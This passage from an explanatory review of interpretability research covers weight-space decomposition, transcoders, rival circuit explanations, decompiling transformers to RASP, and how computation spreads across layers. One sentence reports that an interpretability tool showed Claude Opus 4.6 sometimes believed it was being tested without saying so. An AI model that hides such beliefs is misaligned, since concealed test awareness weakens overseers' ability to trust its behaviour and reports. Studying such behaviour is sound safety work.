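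In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue for looking for a network's mechanisms in its weights, because training encodes the mechanisms there and activations are their result. The weights of a million-weight network can be written as one vector with a million entries. A mechanism can then be another vector of the same length, with non-zero entries in any matrix of any layer. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, then on this view one vector in weight space holds that fact. Subtracting that vector from the weights should affect the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

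*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds the objection that a transcoder may match an MLP's output through a computation the MLP could not perform, because the transcoder is a different kind of function and usually much wider. Pieces of the weights avoid this problem, because any combination of them is a set of weights that the original architecture can run. Weight decomposition also works on attention, which CLTs leave out.

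### Four requirements

A vector can be written as a sum in endless ways, so the pieces have to meet some conditions. A parameter component is one of a set of vectors in weight space that sum to the network's weights, each meant to carry one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues ask for four things:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
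- Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the last requirement, the whole network could count as one component. The third is the strictest. Suppose component A adds 3 to an output and component B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removed all the supposedly idle components together would miss them. Removing either one alone shifts the output by 3, so both count as important.

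The third requirement also rules out cheating with a lookup table. For every training input, someone could invent a component that gives the right output on that input alone, then add a leftover component to make the total correct. This would meet the first two requirements without explaining anything about the network. It fails the third because switching on components invented for other inputs would ruin the output.

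Bushnaq and colleagues call the third requirement mechanistic faithfulness. The term generally refers to how well an explanation identifies the steps the network actually performs, beyond matching its outputs. In principle, an analyst can combine explanations that meet this requirement. If one set of components explains the output on one prompt and another set explains the output on a second prompt, the two sets together should still give roughly the right output on both.

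### Building components from smaller pieces

A component that covers the whole network takes as much memory as the network does, so thousands of them would be impractical. Later methods split each weight matrix into simpler pieces called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix that reads the activations $x$ along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$, so its output is $(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c$. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million entries, while each of its subcomponents can be specified with only 2,000 numbers. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

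A subcomponent belongs to one matrix, but an analyst can treat it as a vector of all the network's weights by filling in zeros for the other matrices. Adding subcomponents from different matrices then gives a component that spans them. In the question detector from earlier sections, one subcomponent would write $0.6v$ in layer 4 and another $0.4v$ in layer 6. If the network needs both on the same inputs, they are candidates for a single component.

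Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents by looking for the shortest description of which groups the network uses. Their cost is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\left(\log_2 k+\alpha r_i\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of token positions at which group $i$ matters, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. The first term is the number of bits it takes to name one group out of $k$. The second charges for the group's size, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily.

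Merging two subcomponents saves a name whenever both matter, but it adds an unnecessary piece whenever only one does. If both matter equally often, and a share $q$ of the positions where one matters also involve the other, merging pays roughly when

$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

With 1,024 groups and $\alpha=20$, for example, the two have to coincide more than 80% of the time.

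### Toy models with functions spread over layers

Braun and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that computes 100 functions, one for each input:

$$y_i=x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i).$$

The network has only 50 neurons, 25 in each of two MLPs. It learns to share them, so that each function uses several neurons in both layers.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition starts with components that are each the same size as the original network. It uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keeps only the highest-scoring ones, and trains those to reproduce the network's output. The training objective also keeps the sum of the components close to the original weights and favors components with simple matrices.

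Most of the resulting components computed a single function, using much the same neurons in both layers as the original network did. Some combined two functions, which happened more often than in a version of the model with all 50 neurons in one layer. The method also required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings, especially the number of components to keep.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) removed that setting in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Their method works with rank-one subcomponents and trains small networks to predict how important each one is on a given input, from $g=0$ to $g=1$. It then multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask,

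$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with $g=1$ always stays intact, while one with $g=0$ can end up anywhere between fully present and fully removed. Training rewards the masked network for matching the original's output and penalizes high values of $g$. A subcomponent should therefore keep a high $g$ only on inputs where removing it does damage.

The stochastic method worked on the two-layer model and on a harder one that computes 102 functions with 51 neurons in three MLPs. The attribution-based method had worked poorly on models with more than two layers. In both models, the stochastic method split the matrices that feed the neurons by function, and each function had pieces in every layer. The matrices that carry the neurons' results back to the residual stream formed one large component that spanned all the layers and was active on every input.

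In the one-layer model, the attribution-based method had divided the output matrix into about 100 parts, roughly one per function, while the stochastic method found a single block. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the earlier result was wrong because the number of components to keep was poorly chosen. They have good supporting evidence, including a closer match to the original network's neurons. But they say they were originally unsure what the right answer was, which weakens the test somewhat, since researchers use toy models in order to know the answer in advance.

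The cross-layer results varied with the random starting values, and the researchers used their knowledge of the task to group the subcomponents themselves. Each function also needs only one non-linear step, so the layers can work in parallel. The models therefore test whether a method can find cross-layer superposition, but they provide little evidence about whether it can separate the steps of a multi-step circuit.

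### From random to adversarial removal

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the stochastic method to small transformers. Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large text collection. They found that random masks were no longer enough.

Random masks test the average case. Suppose 100 unimportant subcomponents each change an output, half of them by +0.01 and half by −0.01. With all of them present, the changes cancel. Random masks typically leave a total of about 0.03 in either direction, but removing only the negative ones, which random sampling would almost never do, leaves 0.5. In decompositions trained with random masks alone, Bushnaq and colleagues found combinations that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

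Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore adds an optimizer that searches for the most damaging masks. The optimizer can weaken only the subcomponents rated unimportant, and training adjusts the decomposition to withstand the damage. Training still uses random masks too, partly to protect average performance.

The search can also be too strict. The small nudges in the example might be ordinary interference between features in superposition, and an unrestricted optimizer could exploit them until all 100 subcomponents seemed important. When evaluating a decomposition, the team makes the optimizer use the same masks for every input in a batch, so it has to find faults that recur across many inputs instead of exploiting the noise in one.

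The team split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 of them mattered at each token position. Keeping only those raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. With random masks on the rest, the loss was 2.84, equivalent to about 27% of training.

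The decomposition held up against adversarial masks only when the search for them was limited. The KL divergence between the original and masked models, which is zero when they predict identical probabilities, was 0.83 after 20 optimization steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. So removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents still ruins the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they don't know how much an analyst needs to combine explanations safely.

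### Comparison with transcoders

The team also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model, then replaced all four MLPs with each method's version. Weight decomposition gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts under every counting method the team used. But the comparison favored weight decomposition because it was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained on the output of each MLP.

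When the team trained the transcoders on the final output too, the lead disappeared, and the results now depended on the transcoders' training inputs. Each transcoder receives either clean inputs, which are what the original model would have produced, or altered inputs, which come from a residual stream that already contains the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in loss.

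| Method | Tested as trained | Tested with the other kind of input |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered inputs | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Weight decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The last row is the same in both columns because the weight decomposition was not trained on either arrangement specifically. The best transcoders are more accurate under the conditions they were trained for, but much worse otherwise. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying each MLP. This seems likely, and it is a better argument for weight decomposition than the original comparison. Transcoders trained one layer at a time performed more consistently, though their loss still rose by 0.56 to 0.99 when the team inserted all four together.

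Weight decomposition also avoided splitting one feature into many. When the team gave it between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, it always used 6,500 to 7,000 of them. Transcoders used nearly all their latents, however large the dictionary. In the smaller of two per-layer transcoder dictionaries, 57% of the latents had more than one match in the larger, compared with 2.7% for subcomponents.

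Transcoders were more consistent between training runs than the weight decomposition, except when they were trained on the final output. The team trained each method from several sets of random starting values and measured how similar the resulting directions were, with 1 meaning identical. Per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81, CLTs scored 0.61, and the weight decomposition scored about 0.5. Transcoders trained on the final output scored slightly lower than the weight decomposition.

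This is awkward for a method that aims to find the network's own mechanisms, since we might expect two successful runs to find the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and that faithfulness matters more than consistency. If they are right, a component from one run would be part of one acceptable account of a behavior rather than the single mechanism behind it.

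### Attention heads, a circuit and an edit

The clearest advantage of decomposing weights is in attention. Earlier work mostly analyzed one head at a time, although several heads can share a computation. A weight matrix in an attention module covers all the heads in its layer, so a subcomponent of the matrix can span those heads.

Many models have a "previous token" head, which mainly attends to the token before the current one. In the second layer of this model, one head fits that description best, but others partly do the same thing. The team traced the behavior to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active on nearly every token. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query subcomponents made no noticeable difference. An analyst who treated each head as a unit would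 have described this one mechanism several times.

The team also traced how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", to which it gives a probability of 59%. They built an attribution graph of subcomponents and kept only those that mattered for this prediction under adversarial masks, which left 150. Two paths contributed most:

- The first layer's MLP responds to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that the word is female to the position of "lost". Removing one subcomponent at the end of this path changed the top prediction to "his".
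- The third layer's MLP responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

When the team pruned the graph without adversarial masks, only six subcomponents remained, almost all from the same two paths. Those six gave "her" a probability of 90%, but adversarial masks on everything else reduced it to below 0.05%, compared with 44% for the larger graph. The six are enough to produce the word, but they leave out the parts of the model that suppress competing predictions. This would also explain why they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same fault, because researchers usually find them without adversarial tests.

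The larger graph gives the strength of each connection on one prompt, but even that graph isn't enough on its own to compute the model's output. The team also leaves most of the 150 subcomponents unexplained.

Finally, the team hand-edited a subcomponent in the third layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. They changed its output direction to strongly favor the letter "o", and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Simply banning or replacing the colon would not have worked, because colons have many other uses.

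They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard way of training a small change to a model's weights. With 10 examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the manual edit did. They also admit that they chose a task that suited the method. The edit is therefore good evidence that they understood what this subcomponent writes, but it doesn't yet show that weight decomposition is a better editing tool.

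### Do the components cross layers?

The original argument was that decomposing weights could find mechanisms that extend over any part of the network. The language model provides good evidence of mechanisms that span attention heads, but much less of mechanisms that span layers. A subcomponent can span heads because they share a matrix, but every subcomponent belongs to a single layer. A component can span several layers only if subcomponents are grouped, and the team rarely grouped them. The princess circuit is mostly connected single-layer parts, much like a graph from per-layer transcoders.

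At least one exception is the component the model uses when it has to close an angle bracket, which has one subcomponent in the second layer's attention and two in the third's. All three respond mainly to opening angle brackets. This is a plausible cross-layer component, but the method groups subcomponents only by whether they matter at the same positions, so it would group these three whether the layers worked in parallel or in sequence. The attribution graph suggests that they do some of both, since part of what the third layer attends to depends on information that the second has already moved.

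Bushnaq and colleagues reply that they did not prioritize grouping because the subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret individually. They did not tune $\alpha$ carefully, and they acknowledge that their method can't group subcomponents that act at different token positions. A query and a key that always work together may therefore stay separate. They suggest grouping subcomponents during training instead of afterwards. This would also make the adversarial test fairer, since the test currently requires the model to keep working without half a mechanism even when the two halves always occur together.

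The methods also still favor computations that fit in one layer. Braun and colleagues note that their measure of simplicity adds up the ranks of a component's matrices, so the same computation can seem more complex when it spans several layers. The stochastic method has a similar bias because it penalizes each important subcomponent separately. A function that needs one subcomponent in a single layer might need four when spread over four layers, and the penalty would then be four times as large. Both papers call for measures that depend less on layers, but neither provides one.

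Scale is the other main limit. The decomposed model is thousands of times smaller than the largest current language models, whereas Anthropic had already trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku by early 2025. The published dimensions of the network that predicts which subcomponents matter imply that it has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Braun and colleagues argue that dictionaries could require just as much compute, since a full analysis needs them at every layer and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Bushnaq and colleagues propose decomposing a model only for a narrow set of inputs, which could take much less compute but would find only the subcomponents that matter for those inputs.

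## The case that a trained network has no source to recover

Work on cross-layer transcoders and parameter components assumes that a network contains features or mechanisms to find, which a sceptic can question. A binary has a source because someone wrote it. In the bill-capping example, a programmer chose to make `cap` a function and `total` a variable, and the compiler then obscured those choices. Nobody makes such choices for a trained network. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce errors. Nothing in this process requires the weights to divide into parts with separate jobs, so there may be no correct modular description to recover.

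Different researchers have arrived at parts of this argument. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous CarolusRenniusVitellius, starts from the idea that training selects among circuits, the parts of a network that produce particular behaviors, roughly as evolution selects among organisms. It concludes that this picture assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as a circuit, and that "we need a clearer ontology of computation in neural networks". The essay still keeps the concept of a circuit and sketches a way to define circuits by looking for things that training selects together.

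Two leading teams no longer treat a full account of a network as their main goal. At Google DeepMind, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were moving away from "the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering of neural networks" and towards solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but it now favors work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable.

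*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces one such translation tool. One copy of a language model describes an activation vector in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. The tool does not divide the model into mechanisms, but it helped show that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so.

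These changes of direction are weak evidence for the sceptic's view, because a team would make the same choice if a full account existed but took too much work to find. Lindsey also gives practical reasons for the change, including the need to investigate misbehavior by deployed models and the concern that a model's written reasoning may reveal less of its thinking as models improve.

Some researchers have become more optimistic over the same period. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are its "legible building blocks". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the cases had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job or two. In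 *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons write instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

If these results hold up, analysts may have readable variables without training a dictionary, but they would not yet have a program. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so analysts still have to decide which neurons belong to one mechanism.

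### Several explanations for one behavior

If a trained network has no single correct explanation, incompatible explanations should pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

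They first looked for circuits that could compute XOR without the rest of the network. They found many that did so perfectly, and the neurons in each could be interpreted as performing several different sets of logical operations. Then they started instead with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could implement each step. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, each in more than one place. They call this "overwhelming evidence of non-identifiability", meaning that more than one explanation meets the field's own criteria.

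The second search used interchange interventions. The researcher copies some activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and checks whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. An even smaller network shows how two accounts can both pass. Let its inputs be $a$ and $b$, and its two neurons

$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b),\qquad t=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1).$$

The network answers 1 if $s-2t$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

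| Inputs equal to 1 | $s$ | $t$ | $s-2t$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One analyst says that $s$ records whether at least one input is 1, that $t$ records whether both are, and that the output step combines them. If we copy $s=2$ into a run where $t=0$, the total is 2 and the answer is 1, as this account predicts. Another analyst says that the two neurons together already represent the XOR answer, and the output step only reads it. Copying both neurons' values from another run always produces that run's answer, so this account also predicts the result correctly. The analysts disagree about whether the network has computed XOR before the output step.

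The second account could be a coarser version of the first, and people often accept explanations at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing explanations that share a goal and a way of simplifying the network. They also ask whether an explanation has to be unique, since it might only need to predict the network's behavior or help someone change it.

Language models are too large to search exhaustively, but Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, exhaustively searched small groups of neurons. Yavuz started from a Goodfire demonstration in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 selected neurons, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers made little difference. This shows that the group matters, but not that the model needs all 18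 neurons or that no other group would have the same effect.

Yavuz used three smaller models and questions that link two facts, such as *The Lion King* to Simba and Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from a question that asked only for the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). An answer counted as flipped if the model now preferred the intermediate answer, Simba, to the final one, Scar. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

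| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Fewest neurons that flip the *Lion King* answer | Flipped questions with two non-overlapping sets that each work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

So an analyst could often name either of two groups with no neuron in common, and each would pass the test, which is a problem for anyone who calls one group "the circuit". It is weaker evidence of rival mechanisms, because the neurons' effects were mostly additive. If twelve neurons each push the answer a little and any four are enough, many sets of four will work, though all twelve may belong to one mechanism. Non-overlapping sets were also more common when the model was less confident and a smaller push would change its answer. They appeared for 13 of 15 low-confidence questions and 4 of 13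 high-confidence ones, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between low and high confidence after seeing some of the results.

A second experiment shows that a group of neurons can easily pass the usual checks. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly constant across questions. The model relied on these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they held information about any particular city.

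Circuits can also change with the researcher's choices. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that using different examples of the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews similar evidence, including a finding that different prompt templates for a single task produce systematically different circuits. Its title suggests that the circuits differ only on the surface. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, varies seven choices that an analyst could defend and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

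### Standards for a good decompilation

A defender of reverse engineering can reply that decompilers don't recover a unique source either. Many source programs can compile to the same binary, yet analysts still find decompilers useful. Whether the lack of a unique source matters depends on the standard an explanation has to meet.

Semantic equivalence is the most basic standard. Abusabha and Hwang describe FoxDec, a decompiler that puts soundness ahead of readability. It checks its control-flow recovery with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument, and produces recompilable C. Most decompilers offer weaker guarantees. D-Helix, a testing framework from 2024, recompiles decompiled functions and uses symbolic execution to compare them with the originals. In its developers' tests on about 93,000 functions decompiled by Ghidra and angr, it flagged 4,515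 (nearly 5%) as incorrect.

A decompiled program can also be equivalent to the original binary without helping a reader understand it. For example, a C program that stores the binary's bytes in an array and simulates the processor running them would behave identically to the original.

Decompetition uses a stricter standard, byte-identical recompilation. Analysts can stop when the bytes match, and they can check this without seeing the original source. A system called BED searches for a match by assembling candidate programs from a collection of human-written code, compiling them, and keeping those whose bytes are closest to the target. According to Abusabha and Hwang, its success depends on whether the collection contains suitable code, and it doesn't scale easily to varied programs. Byte-identical recompilation is stricter than most readers need, since correct and readable code may compile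 to different bytes.

Judging decompiled code by its closeness to the source favors the structure that the programmer chose. SAILR's developers measured this closeness by comparing control-flow graphs, but researchers can only measure it on programs whose source they have. In *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues* (2024), Dramko and colleagues compared the output of four decompilers with the original C and catalogued defects beyond missing names and types. An analyst with an unknown binary can use such a catalogue to decide what to distrust in a decompiler's output, but can't calculate how close that output is to the source.

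Usefulness to a reader arguably matters most, and it is the hardest to measure. These standards can also conflict. For example, flattened code behaves identically to the original but is much harder to follow.

In their review of 66 studies, Abusabha and Hwang complain that even with these standards, the field lacks reliable ground truth and standardized benchmarks. Researchers can compile their own test programs and keep the source, but the source doesn't always show the right answer for a particular piece of the binary, as Yang and colleagues found with inlined functions.

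So neither field can expect a unique answer, and both have trouble scoring the answers they get. But decompilation has an objective minimum standard, which is that the decompiled program must behave the same as the original on every input.

### Why equivalence is harder for networks

A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the original network gives "Austin" a probability of 80% and a simplified version gives it 72%. "Austin" is the most likely token in both, but the two aren't equivalent, and whether the gap matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. The analyst has to choose how to measure the difference and how much of it to tolerate, because nothing in the network determines either choice.

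Some tolerance is necessary because the replacements are approximate. Cross-layer transcoders leave errors, and even a high replacement score doesn't mean the explanation reproduces the model's output. Small differences also add up over a long response. If a simplified model picks the same next token 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 37% chance of reproducing a 100-token passage exactly. People treat errors in decompiled programs as bugs to fix, but in a network explanation it is hard to tell an error from a detail the analyst deliberately left out.

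With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible prompts of ten tokens, so researchers can test only a tiny sample, usually of ordinary text. Decompiler developers often rely on samples too, but for short pieces of code they can sometimes use a constraint solver to prove equivalence.

The result also depends heavily on how hard the tester looks for failures, as the adversarial tests of weight decomposition showed. A sceptic can always ask for a harder test, and if it finds failures, a defender can still call them irrelevant.

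Like the C program that simulates a processor, the network's own weights are a perfectly equivalent description that doesn't help anyone understand its behavior. A useful account must be short as well as accurate, and for most networks nobody knows how short an accurate account can be.

### Compiling programs into transformers

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by building transformers that do have a source. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A RASP program can select positions and combine the values found there, as attention does, and it can apply a function to each position separately, as an MLP does. For example, to fetch the previous token, a program selects the position just before the current one and copies the token from there.

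Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains, Tracr turns operations on single positions into MLP weights and uses heuristics to assign the program's components to layers. It stores different variables in perpendicular directions. An analyst who decompiles such a network can check the result against the original program and knows that the compiler chose the layers.

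This also makes it possible to produce training data for a decompiler. In one project, a researcher generated random RASP programs, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a transformer to translate the weights back into code. The data set eventually contained about 550,000 examples. The researcher reported that 73% of outputs were functionally equivalent to the original program, judged by running the code, but only 26% matched it token for token.

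The decompiler succeeded almost three times as often when judged by semantic equivalence as when judged by exact match. Most of the programs that were equivalent but not exact matches had their operations in a different order or used a different function that gave the same results on the possible inputs. Instruction scheduling creates the same ambiguity about order.

The test was much easier than decompiling an ordinary network because the weights were sparse, with clear geometric patterns and no superposition. The data set may also have been unrepresentative, since it excluded more than half of the randomly generated programs because Tracr couldn't compile them or took too long. The decompiler had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it could translate, so this approach would be impractical for a large language model.

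Above all, the researcher knew that every network contained a short program. The 73% result shows that a model can learn to recover such a program from tidy weights, but not that training produces one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* mentions a method for converting a compiled transformer into one whose weights are distributed like those of a trained network. This could test whether a decompiler works on messy representations, but it couldn't answer the sceptic's objection, because the converted network started out as a program.

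### Extracting programs from trained networks

A better test uses networks that were trained rather than compiled. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers in the normal way on tasks such as sorting numbers, copying strings and checking brackets, then tried to extract a program from each.

Their method first translates the whole network into a dialect called D-RASP. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace each of the network's rescaling steps. Instead of treating the residual stream as one vector, the program creates a separate variable for each path by which information can reach a layer. It starts with two variables, one for tokens and one for positions. In a layer with four attention heads, each head creates a new version of every existing variable, and the MLP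 adds one more. The number of variables therefore grows as

$$2\to 11\to 56\to 281\to 1{,}406$$

over four layers. The number of lines grows faster still, because attention compares variables in pairs. For one four-layer network with four heads per layer, the full program had 16,201,616 lines.

In the second step, Huang and colleagues looked for a short program inside the long one. They removed connections that had little effect on the network's predictions, then tried to replace the remaining learned operations with simple ones, such as "select the previous position". They called a decompilation successful if, on at least 90% of test inputs, the short program made the same prediction as the network at every position that counted in training.

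For the task of finding the most common character in a string, they decompiled both the four-layer network and a one-layer network whose full program had 56 lines. Both programs shrank to equivalent three-line programs that count the characters and output the one with the highest count. The two networks therefore used the same algorithm, although their different numbers of layers made their literal translations very different.

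A network trained to copy strings that have no repeated characters also yielded a readable program. At each position, the program records the previous character. To choose the next output, it finds the position where the recorded character matches the current one and copies the character at that position. If the string is `KQZ` and the program has just written `K`, it finds the position that follows `K` and outputs `Q`. Researchers had already proposed this algorithm, but the method extracted it automatically.

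Whether decompilation worked depended strongly on whether the network could handle longer inputs than it was trained on. The researchers trained the networks on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on lengths from 51 to 150.

| Tasks | Networks that handled longer inputs | Networks that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | Decompiled for 8 of 8 | Decompiled for 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | Decompiled for 9 of 14 | Decompiled for 0 of 3 |

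These results answer the simplest version of the sceptic's argument. Nobody wrote programs for these networks, but training still produced computations that short programs describe well. This makes sense for tasks with a simple rule, because a network that has learned the rule can apply it at any length, while one that has memorized patterns may fail on longer inputs.

The failures leave open a narrower claim, that some trained networks have no source to recover. Huang and colleagues suggest that the networks they couldn't decompile rely on "more entangled, non-program-like mechanisms", and they regard this as a finding about transformers rather than a failure of the method. That may be right for the networks that couldn't handle longer inputs, but it is less convincing for the five formal languages where the network generalized and decompilation still failed. The team acknowledges that the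 method can miss a short program, for example when the rescaling steps have no good linear replacement.

The programs extracted from networks with different random starting values also sometimes differed, though they were often similar. The team found two distinct solutions for copying strings in which no pair of neighboring characters repeats. One looks up sequences of three characters with an operation at each position, while the other uses only attention. Different solutions in separate networks needn't conflict, unlike the rival explanations of a single XOR network, since two programmers can also solve the same problem in different ways.

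Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple RASP program could describe a whole language model, because language models are trained on such varied data. They think it more plausible that a language model contains small programs for particular tasks. Researchers have already found one good candidate in real language models, where some attention heads continue repeated text in essentially the same way as the string-copying program.

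## How far computations in language models spread across layers

If most computations take place within one or two layers, an analyst who studies one layer at a time misses little. The evidence so far suggests that many features persist in the residual stream across many layers, and that large models spread the computation of each prediction across their later layers. There are also chains in which one layer depends on a distinct result from an earlier layer, but they seem to be short.

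A computation can involve several layers in different ways, and they call for different tools:

| What happens | Suitable tool |
|---|---|
| One layer writes a feature, which then stays in the stream | A probe or SAE at any layer where it is present |
| Several layers each add part of a feature | A crosscoder, a cross-layer transcoder or a group of parameter components |
| Two layers perform the same computation with separate weights | A comparison of behavior, as with inlined functions |
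| A later layer transforms an earlier layer's result | An attribution graph that keeps the steps apart |

### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighboring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The altered models typically kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, although disturbing the first layer ruined the predictions. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. This suggests that neighboring layers often don't depend on each other's output, so there is some flexibility in the order of their operations.

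Lad and colleagues also proposed that inference has four stages with fuzzy boundaries. The first layers combine nearby tokens into words and names, and the next ones build features from the context. From about halfway, many neurons together turn those features into a prediction, and the last layers remove features that would add noise to it. If the stages are real, a layer's position roughly indicates what it does, but most stages cover many layers.

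Swapping two layers tests whether their order matters, but not whether they do the same job. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, therefore added a second test, which copies one layer's weights over another's, and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered models' predictions. In GPT-2-Medium, copying gave a divergence below 0.1 for 22 of the 23 neighboring pairs. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the average for neighboring pairs was 1.13. Swapping never did more damage than copying in any model Garcia tested, so two layers can do different work even when their order matters fairly little.

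The GPT-2 result is weak evidence of duplicated computation, because copying also does little damage if neither layer matters much. Similar activations are also a poor guide to duplication. When Garcia deleted one layer from Qwen3-8B, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by 9.6% if the layer was chosen by how similar its activations were to another layer's, but by only 2.5% if it was chosen by the swap test.

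Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the dependence between layers more directly. They skipped one layer and recorded how much each later layer's contribution changed. If layer $m$ normally adds $c_m$ to the stream and adds $\bar c_m$ after the skip, the relative change is

$$\frac{\lVert c_m-\bar c_m\rVert}{\lVert c_m\rVert}.$$

Suppose layer 6 did nothing except add $0.4v$ to the question detector described earlier. The change from skipping layer 4 would be 0 if layer 6 still added $0.4v$, and 1 if it added nothing.

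In their main tests, Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten math word problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network often changed the computations in later layers considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less. The second-half layers were just as important for the current prediction but had almost no effect on predictions for later tokens. The researchers conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction through important but independent computations.

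This is good evidence that layers build something jointly, at least for the prediction itself. It doesn't rule out multi-step circuits in the second half, because a small circuit might contribute too little to a layer's output to affect the measure much.

The team also compared two separately trained Qwen models of different depths. They fitted linear maps from each layer of the shallower model to each layer of the deeper one, and the maps fit best between layers at the same relative depth. They take this to mean that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. This interpretation is plausible, but a good linear map shows only that two layers hold similar information, which the models could compute in different steps.

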